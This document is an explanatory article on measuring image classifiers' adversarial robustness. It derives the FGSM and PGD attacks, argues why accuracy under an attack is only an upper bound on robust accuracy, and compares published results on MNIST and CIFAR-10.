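# PGD accuracy as the measure of adversarial robustness, and why PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM

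## What robust accuracy is and what an attack can show about it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. For image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, researchers usually report robustness as the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has slightly changed their pixels. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps. It replaced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes one large step and leaves more images correctly classified. Many papers treat a model's accuracy under PGD, called PGD accuracy, as its robustness, although PGD is only one of the attacks that a robust model must withstand.

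### Adversarial examples and the loss

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that adding a barely noticeable perturbation to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the perturbations by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed them mainly to the networks' largely linear behaviour. When the output responds linearly to many pixels, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the output. Theoretical work on why networks have this weakness was still appearing in 2026, for instance *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

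A classifier of this kind computes one raw score per class, its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and outputs the class with the highest score. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum turns them into probabilities. Both training and attacks work with a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the true class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$:

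$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this number, while an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

### The threat model and the budget

A claim of robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most PGD evaluations, the attacker aims to cause any wrong answer and has white-box access, which is full knowledge of the architecture and weights, and hence of the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Many real attackers know less. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. They add that robustness to a white-box attacker implies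 robustness to a less informed one, but not the reverse.

The capability is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the largest change that the attacker may make to any single pixel. The set of images within reach is the l-infinity ball around the original $x$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}$$

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 0.3 on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). An ordinary image file stores each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels. Some papers write this budget as 8, and others round it to 0.031.

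The budget for MNIST can be almost ten times that for CIFAR-10 because MNIST images are nearly binary. Each pixel either has ink or doesn't, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and people can often still read a digit after changes of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 makes most pictures unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues.

The ball approximates a vaguer requirement, that the change should not alter what the picture shows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopt budgets from the literature on that ground in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models. The approximation is crude. Some critics object that a real attacker could step outside the ball by rotating the picture or changing it in some other way that doesn't look suspicious. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but think that a model which fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic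 threats too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out nearly all the images that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has altered at that budget.

### Robust accuracy

A model is robust at an image if it outputs the true class at every point of the ball around that image. Robust accuracy is the share of the $n$ test images where this holds:

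$$\text{RA}_\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

The minimum is 1 if the model classifies every point in the ball correctly and 0 otherwise. The original image lies in its own ball, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Random noise is a poor way to estimate a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in such a system. Checking every image in the ball is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 integer levels, so a single ball contains about $10^{3780}$ images. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and exact verification (which either finds an adversarial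 example or proves that none exists) does not scale to large ones. The true value is therefore unknown for most models of interest. Many papers nevertheless use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of images that survive a particular attack, and much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish that share from the true value.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of training a robust model as a single formula, which for the l-infinity ball comes to this:

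$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L_\theta(x', y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L_\theta$ for its loss with those weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that raises the loss the most, which is the attacker's problem when the network is fixed. FGSM and PGD both solve this problem approximately. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep this worst loss small.

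Adversarial training puts the formula into practice. Each step attacks the current model, then updates its weights on the altered images with their true labels, so the next attacks target the updated model. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make this computationally practical. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.25, the training cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD.

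The inner maximum is closely related to robust accuracy but measures loss rather than wrong labels. Attacks increase cross-entropy because labels change abruptly at a decision boundary and provide no gradient to follow. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use a toy network with two inputs and three classes to show that the point with the highest loss can be classified correctly even when another point within the budget is not. For the input (−0.5, 0.4), with true class 0 and a budget of 0.1, cross-entropy peaks at 0.978 in the corner (−0.4, 0.3), where the network is still correct. In the corner (−0.4, 0.5), the loss is lower, at 0.967, but the network is wrong. An attack that found the maximum loss and checked only its final point would therefore count this input as robust.

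### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Let $A$ be any attack, that is, any procedure that takes an image $x$ and returns some point $A(x)$ in the ball. If the model misclassifies $A(x)$, the model is not robust at $x$, and no later evidence can reverse that, because the counterexample is in hand. If the model classifies $A(x)$ correctly, one point out of an astronomical number has turned out harmless. So for every attack, good or bad:

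$$\text{RA}_\epsilon(f) \le \text{accuracy of } f \text{ under } A$$

A useless attack that returned the image unchanged would satisfy this too, with ordinary accuracy on the right-hand side.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack can work. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain that the loss on an ordinary test set is an unbiased estimate that may err in either direction, but the result of an attack can err only by making the model look more robust than it is. They call the size of this error the model's obscurity to that attack. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

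Each successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, so successes from different attacks can be combined. For example, a model might classify images 1 to 9 of a ten-image test set correctly before any attack and misclassify image 10.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| A or B, image by image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40% |

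Attack A is stronger by total, but B breaks image 5, which A misses. Together, the attacks show that the model is not robust at five of the nine images it originally classified correctly. Counting only the images that the model classifies correctly under both attacks gives 40%, which is lower than either total. All three figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lowest is nearest the true value. Even 40% may be too high. If image 6 has an adversarial example that neither attack finds, robust accuracy is at most 30%.

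Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report cases of this. The four attacks that make up AutoAttack left accuracies of 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44% on one CIFAR-10 defence whose designers had reported 52.4%. The first figure equals the model's accuracy on untouched images, so that attack never succeeded. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeded on it lowered the accuracy to 18.50%. Combining attacks often gains much less. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, the best single attack left 44.28% and the four together left 44.04%.

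### Why the budget must accompany the figure

A larger ball contains every smaller one around the same image, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 and found that its accuracy under PGD dropped sharply just beyond that value. A robust accuracy percentage means very little without its budget, and two models' percentages are comparable only at the same budget.

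No classifier can be robust if the attacker's budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. (A change of 0.5 is already enough, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1.) A deterministic classifier gives the grey image the same label whatever the picture originally showed, so its robust accuracy at this budget is at most 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

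They raised the point against an earlier paper on adversarial training by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 with FGSM as the only attack. No classifier can be that accurate at that budget, so the 70% was due to adversarial examples that FGSM failed to find. Most inflated figures are harder to spot, because high robust accuracy is not impossible at the usual budgets.

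### The argument for PGD accuracy

With these definitions, the case for reporting PGD accuracy comes down to four premises.

1. Robustness at a given budget is worst-case accuracy within the ball.
2. Every attack overestimates this value, or at best equals it, so the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy is the best guide.
3. At the same budget, PGD leaves lower accuracy than FGSM.
4. No practical attack leaves much lower accuracy than PGD.

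Therefore PGD accuracy is a good estimate of robustness.

Premise 1 is a definition, and the doubts about it concern whether the ball contains the changes that matter and whether 8/255 is a sensible size for it. Someone who rejects this choice of ball can still accept everything that follows as a statement about that ball.

Premise 2 follows from the upper-bound inequality without any experiment, because the lowest of several upper bounds is the closest to the true value. But this only holds for one model at a time. Suppose model X has a PGD accuracy of 50% and a robust accuracy of 20%, while model Y has 45% and 43%. If no other attack lowers either model's accuracy further, PGD gives the best available estimate for each, but it ranks X above Y even though Y is more robust. Comparing models by PGD accuracy requires the gap between PGD accuracy and robust accuracy to be small, or at least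 similar across models.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. The third compares two specific attacks, and anyone with a model and a graphics card can test it. The fourth covers every practical attack, including those nobody has yet devised, and the argument depends mostly on it. Even if no practical attack finds more adversarial examples than PGD, concluding that few more exist requires a further step. Without the fourth premise, the first three establish only that PGD accuracy is closer to the true value than FGSM accuracy is, and both could still be far from it.

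## How FGSM and PGD search the ball

FGSM and PGD search the ball by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM computes this gradient once, at the original image, whereas PGD recomputes it after every small step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call the two approaches one-step and iterative.

### Deriving FGSM

Let $g$ be the gradient at the original image $x$. Its entry $g_i$ is the slope of the loss in pixel $i$, meaning how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. If the changes $\delta_i$ are small, the loss at the altered image is roughly

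$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

FGSM maximises the right-hand side with every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the best change to one pixel doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Where the slope is positive, the best change is $+\epsilon$. Where it is negative, the best change is $-\epsilon$. In both cases the pixel adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss, which gives

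$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A final clip keeps the pixels within their valid range.

If the $n$ slopes have average size $m$, the predicted gain is $\epsilon m n$, which quantifies Goodfellow and colleagues' point that many small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the predicted gain at $\epsilon = 8/255$ is about $96m$, even though each value contributes only about $0.03m$ on average.

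The sign function discards the size of each slope. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 changes by as much as one with a slope of 10, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one less would not allow another to change more. If the limit applied to the total length of the perturbation instead, pixels would have to share it, and the best move would be in the direction of $g$.

For a linear loss the approximation is an equality, so FGSM finds the true maximum. It also finds the true maximum for two-class logistic regression. The loss there is a curved function of the pixels, but it always rises with one weighted sum of them, so maximising the sum maximises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Since the attack is exact here, the remaining 1% is the model's robust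 accuracy, and no other attack within that budget could lower it. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that PGD reduces to FGSM on a linear model, so the extra steps gain nothing.

The guarantee fails with three or more classes, even if every logit is linear. The gradient of cross-entropy mixes the weights of all the classes in proportion to their current probabilities, and those probabilities shift as the image changes.

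### What the linear approximation leaves out

The next term of the expansion describes how the slopes themselves change:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope in pixel $i$ changes with pixel $j$. No entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in size, so the new term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \sum_{i,j} |H_{ij}|$. Doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the gain that FGSM predicts and quadruples the possible error in that prediction.

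*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) adds that perturbations with the same largest pixel change can differ in overall length, and that the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter ones. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount unless the slope for that pixel is exactly zero, so it lands on a corner of the ball, as far from the original image as the budget allows. FGSM therefore relies on the linear approximation at the distance where it is least accurate.

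Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are exactly linear in the pixels between the points where units switch on or off, and most of the nonlinearity comes from this switching. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in a small CIFAR-10 network. It also changed the selected input in 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. Larger perturbation budgets switched more units. The gradient at the original image contains no information about units that are off there but turn on as the image is perturbed.

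### PGD step by step

Given a budget $\epsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, PGD attacks one image as follows:

1. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel, and clip the result to valid pixel values. This is the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $u = x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))$.
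4. Return any pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value: $x^{t+1}_i = \min\{1,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; u_i\}\}$.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as time allows, and count the image as broken if any run makes the network misclassify it.

Line 4 is the projection in the attack's name. It enforces both the budget and the pixel range. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 0.98 can fall to about 0.949 but rise only to 1. The budget is always measured from the original image $x$, so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$, however many steps the attack takes.

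Each PGD step is a small FGSM step from the current point, using a new gradient. The error from ignoring curvature is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$ per step, and a pixel needs $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps to move by $\epsilon$, so the total error is roughly proportional to $\epsilon\alpha$. FGSM's single step has an error proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so with $\alpha = \epsilon/10$, PGD's error is about a tenth of FGSM's. More importantly, recomputing the gradient lets PGD change direction when a slope changes sign.

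The procedure without lines 1 and 6 is older than PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* as the basic iterative method, with the clipping formula above written for pixel values from 0 to 255. It starts at the original image and changes each pixel by one level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, so that a pixel could reach the edge of the ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At a budget of 8 this gives ten steps, so a pixel can take at most one step in the wrong direction and still reach the opposite edge.

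Mądry and colleagues ran the attack repeatedly from random starting points to explore a large part of the loss surface around each image. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the random start as the difference between PGD and the basic iterative method.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading because the attack increases the loss. It is descent only on the negative of the loss, which is how Mądry and colleagues treat it. Cevher (2024) also points out in lecture notes that textbook projected gradient ascent moves along the gradient itself, while practitioners prefer to repeat the FGSM step.

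Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. A signed step of 2/255 moves a pixel by two levels whether the gradient is large or tiny. When Yang and colleagues ran PGD with the raw gradient, they had to search step sizes from 1 to over 30,000, whereas for the signed version they searched from a fifth of the budget to twice the budget.

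Yang and colleagues also found that taking the sign of the gradient makes the attack modestly stronger. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, seven signed steps moved 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the ball and reduced accuracy to 43.19%. Seven raw-gradient steps moved 59.1% of pixel values to the edge and reduced accuracy to 44.54%. They attribute the difference to the larger changes that the sign produces. But the sign isn't essential, because their own variant uses raw gradients and reduced accuracy further, to 42.88%. That variant keeps an unclipped running total of the gradients and clips it only to compute the next gradient.

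### A two-pixel example

The effect of a changing slope is easiest to see with two pixels, each of which may change by at most 1. Let the loss, measured from its value at the original image, be

$$L(d_1, d_2) = d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 - d_1 d_2$$

and suppose that the network misclassifies the input when this exceeds 1. The slopes are $1 - d_2$ in the first pixel and $0.2 - d_1$ in the second.

At the origin both slopes are positive (1 and 0.2), so FGSM moves to $(1, 1)$. The linear approximation gives a loss of 1.2 there, but it omits the product term, which subtracts 1. The actual loss is 0.2, so the attack fails.

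For comparison, here is PGD with a step size of 0.25, also started at the origin.

| Step | Slopes before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.2375 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.8875 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 5 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 1.6 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.8) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

PGD's first step goes in the same direction as FGSM's. It takes $d_1$ past 0.2, where the slope in the second pixel turns negative, and from then on PGD lowers that pixel. The fourth step brings the loss above 1, so the input is an adversarial example. From the fifth step onward, clipping holds the first pixel at 1. The attack ends at $(1, -1)$, where the loss is highest in the ball.

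A different starting point can prevent this. At $(-0.5, 0.8)$ the slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the first step raises both pixels, and clipping leaves the attack at $(-0.25, 1)$. The loss is 0.2 everywhere along the edge where $d_2 = 1$, so the slope in the first pixel is now zero. The second slope is 0.45, but that pixel is already at its limit. Further steps change nothing, and the run ends well short of the loss of 1.8 at one of the corners.

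For this loss and step size, starting points in about 14% of the ball lead to the same trap, and all others reach $(1, -1)$ if the run is long enough. A single random start therefore fails about 14% of the time, while three independent starts all fail about 0.3% of the time. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, nobody can calculate the share of failing starts in advance, so evaluators choose a number of restarts and hope it is enough.

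A random start tends to shorten the perturbation if the attack takes only one step. A pixel that begins below the centre of its range and moves up by $\epsilon$ ends inside the ball, not at its edge. The typical overall length of the perturbation is then about 82% of FGSM's, based on a formula that Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive. Lee and Chandrakasan tested a random-start FGSM, which typically takes a step of half the budget, on eight networks at 4/255. Even with repeated starts, it reduced accuracy less than ordinary FGSM did on six of them. An attack with many steps can make up the lost distance.

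### Whether PGD must beat FGSM

PGD becomes FGSM if it takes one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. An attacker who could pick the best PGD settings for each image would therefore never do worse than FGSM. But evaluators fix the settings in advance, usually with small steps and a random start, and no theorem guarantees that such a run succeeds wherever FGSM does.

FGSM can succeed where PGD fails, even with a single pixel. Let the loss be $3d - 9d^2 + 8d^3$, with $d$ between −1 and 1 and the same threshold of 1. The slope at the origin is 3, so FGSM moves to $d = 1$, where the loss is 2, and succeeds. PGD from the origin with a step of 0.1 moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, passing a small peak at 0.25. It then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3, with a loss of about 0.3. The loss falls slightly between 0.25 and 0.5 before rising again, and PGD's steps are too short to cross this dip, which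 FGSM skips in its single step.

Random restarts also help here, because any start above 0.5 climbs to 1. Those starts make up a quarter of the ball, so 20 runs would all fail only about 0.3% of the time. An evaluator can also cover such cases by running both PGD and FGSM and counting an attack as successful if either one succeeds.

Only measurement can therefore show whether PGD leaves fewer images correctly classified than FGSM over a whole test set. The derivation gives a reason to expect that it does, because curvature hurts one long step more than many short ones.

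### Settings, reach and cost

The step size and the number of steps determine how far a pixel can move. This distance matters because a random start may put a pixel at one edge of its range when the loss is highest at the other. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, and used longer runs for their hardest tests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion evaluated with 50 steps from each of ten starts. The table shows how far a pixel can move in a single run under these settings and how many gradients the whole attack needs.

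| Attack | Steps × step size | Farthest travel | Ball width | Starts | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 × $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | 2$\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, $\epsilon$ = 8/255 | 10 × 1/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 | 1 | 10 |
| PGD in training, CIFAR-10 | 7 × 2/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 | 1 | 7 |
| PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 × 2/255 | 40/255 | 16/255 | 1 | 20 |
| PGD, 50 steps and 10 starts, CIFAR-10 | 50 × 2/255 | 100/255 | 16/255 | 10 | 500 |
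| PGD in training, MNIST | 40 × 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 40 |
| Hardest PGD test, MNIST | 100 × 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 20 | 2,000 |

FGSM and the basic iterative method start at the centre of the ball, so they need to travel only half its width to reach an edge. The 40-step MNIST attack starts at a random point, and its steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value therefore ends at most 0.1 above it, even if every step raises it. With a uniformly random start, a third of the possible starting values are too far from any given edge for the attack to reach it. These figures are arithmetic on the attack's settings, not a finding of Mądry and colleagues.

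The shortfall is smaller in practice than this suggests, because MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1. A pixel at 0 can only increase, so its range is 0.3 wide and 40 steps cover it easily. Only pixels that start between 0.1 and 0.9 have a range wider than 0.4. The 100-step version does not have this shortfall.

Even when its steps can cover the distance, a short PGD run can stop before it finds an adversarial example. Lee and Chandrakasan compared two CIFAR-10 networks under PGD with a limit on the perturbation's overall length. After five steps, a network trained with a steadily increasing penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy, while one trained without the penalty kept 0.12%. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy had fallen below 0.1%. The penalty had made adversarial examples slower to find but not much rarer. Reports of PGD accuracy should therefore state the number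 of steps as well as the perturbation budget.

Signed steps of a fixed size don't shrink near a peak, so the attack keeps stepping over a peak inside the ball and cannot settle on it, however many steps it takes, as in the one-pixel example. Later attacks adjust the step size automatically.

Nearly all the computation in either attack goes into gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, FGSM needs 10,000 gradients and PGD-20 needs 200,000. The hardest MNIST test, also on 10,000 images, would need 20 million if every image went through every restart. An evaluator can skip images that the model misclassified in an earlier run, but this saves little computation on a robust model because it still classifies most images correctly.

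An evaluation needs this computation only once, but adversarial training repeats it at every weight update, and the update itself needs one more gradient computation. Training with seven-step PGD therefore takes eight gradient computations per batch of images, compared with two for FGSM, or about four times as much compute. This is why researchers have kept trying to make FGSM training work.

### Where the two attacks agree

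PGD's extra steps change the outcome only if some slope changes sign along the way. If no slope changes sign anywhere in the ball, each pixel has one direction that always raises the loss, even if the slopes vary greatly in size. The loss is then highest at the corner FGSM picks, and PGD reaches the same corner given enough steps.

In the two-pixel example, shrinking the budget from 1 to a small enough $b$ produces this situation. FGSM moves to $(b, b)$, where the loss is $1.2b - b^2$, while the loss at $(b, -b)$ is $0.8b + b^2$. For any budget below 0.2, FGSM's corner has the higher loss, and both slopes stay positive throughout the ball. At $b = 0.1$, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.12 and the true value is 0.11. Cutting the budget to a tenth of the original therefore reduces the error from 1 to 0.01.

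Mądry and colleagues report the same tendency in real networks. At small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds adversarial examples near those found by PGD. How small the budget must be depends on the network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. It equals 1 for a linear loss and is about 0 when the gradients are almost perpendicular. They trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and for roughly the first 22 passes through the training data the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, within a single pass at the same budget, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and the two losses were no longer close.

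An average over random points may be too favourable to FGSM, which moves in a particular direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples, under which an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same linear region. The non-linearity matters less for the attack itself, because FGSM needs the slopes to keep their signs along the step, and they can do so even if their values change slightly many times.

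Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, a method for faster adversarial training, measure the change along the attack's own path. They take the cosine between the gradient before a step and the gradient after it. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they show that

$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \left\| \left(\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}\right)_{\perp g} \right\|^2$$

where the subscript keeps only the part perpendicular to $g$. Curvature that merely makes the gradient longer or shorter drops out, and what remains is curvature that turns it. In the two-pixel example the gradient is $(1, 0.2)$ at the origin and $(0, -0.8)$ where FGSM lands. The cosine between them is about −0.2, a clear sign that the first direction was no longer a good one.

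The check requires one extra gradient computation and can miss a bend in the loss between the two points. The one-pixel loss has a slope of 3 at the start and 9 at the point FGSM reaches, so the cosine between the two gradients is exactly 1. But small-step PGD from the same start never gets past the dip between those points.

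## FGSM and PGD accuracy measured at the same budget

Mądry and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the same networks and test images, with full access to the networks' gradients. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and they had trained both networks to resist PGD attacks at those budgets. The MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. The CIFAR-10 network is a residual network made ten times wider than the original.

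| Dataset | Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | – | – | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| MNIST | PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | – | 87.3% |
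| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | 30 | 1 | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |

Every PGD run left lower accuracy than FGSM, by up to 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on MNIST. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about half a point, too small for chance to explain these gaps. The MNIST gap is smaller in points but larger relative to FGSM's effect. FGSM lowered that network's accuracy by 3.2 points from its clean value, while the strongest PGD run lowered it by 9.5, about three times as much.

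The Carlini–Wagner loss replaces cross-entropy with the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true class's logit. Using it made PGD slightly weaker on both networks, while targeting a chosen wrong class made PGD slightly stronger on MNIST. These variations moved accuracy by a percentage point or less, much less than changing the number of steps and restarts did.

### What the lower figure proves

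Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and its FGSM accuracy overstated robust accuracy by at least 10.3 points. PGD found adversarial examples for at least 1,030 test images on which FGSM failed. The number may be higher, because FGSM may have succeeded on some images where PGD failed.

These results can't show how far robust accuracy lies below 45.8%. On MNIST, accuracy was still falling when the tests stopped, with no sign of a floor in the four PGD figures. Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered it by 1.4 points with a single start and by 1.1 points with 20 starts, though some of the drop may come from the limited reach of the 40-step run.

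On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD from seven steps to 20 lowered the network's accuracy by 4.2 points, so testing only against the seven-step attack used in training would have overstated its robustness by at least that much. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly. This is better evidence than the MNIST results that no attack could lower accuracy further, but it is not proof, and AutoAttack later fooled the network on slightly more of the images.

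The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy also depends on the budget. Teymourian and colleagues report both for a smaller residual network trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 70.87% | 70.50% | 0.37 |
| 5/255 | 64.14% | 63.10% | 1.04 |
| 9/255 | 50.86% | 45.94% | 4.92 |
| 13/255 | 40.66% | 30.32% | 10.34 |
| 17/255 | 31.47% | 16.96% | 14.51 |

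Between 3/255 and 13/255, the budget grows a little over fourfold and the gap grows about 28-fold. That fits the earlier argument that FGSM's error grows roughly with the square of the budget, although that argument concerns the loss, and accuracy may not change in the same way. At 3/255, FGSM would have given an evaluator almost the same accuracy as PGD. The network and the attack settings must also affect the gap, because Mądry and colleagues' gap of 10.3 points at 8/255 is about twice the gap in this table at 9/255.

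### Networks without a defence

FGSM alone is enough to show that many ordinarily trained networks are not robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on unaltered images, it reached 99.2% accuracy on clean test images and 6.4% under FGSM, which left little accuracy for PGD to remove. FGSM reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10. The table compares ordinary training with PGD training for the original residual network and the widened one, all at a budget of 8/255.

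| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Original | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is larger on the undefended networks (27 and 29 points) than on the PGD-trained ones (8 and 10). Adding a random start to FGSM did not close the gap. Accuracy under this attack was still 25.1% on the undefended wide network, and on the PGD-trained wide network it was 60.3%, higher than under ordinary FGSM.

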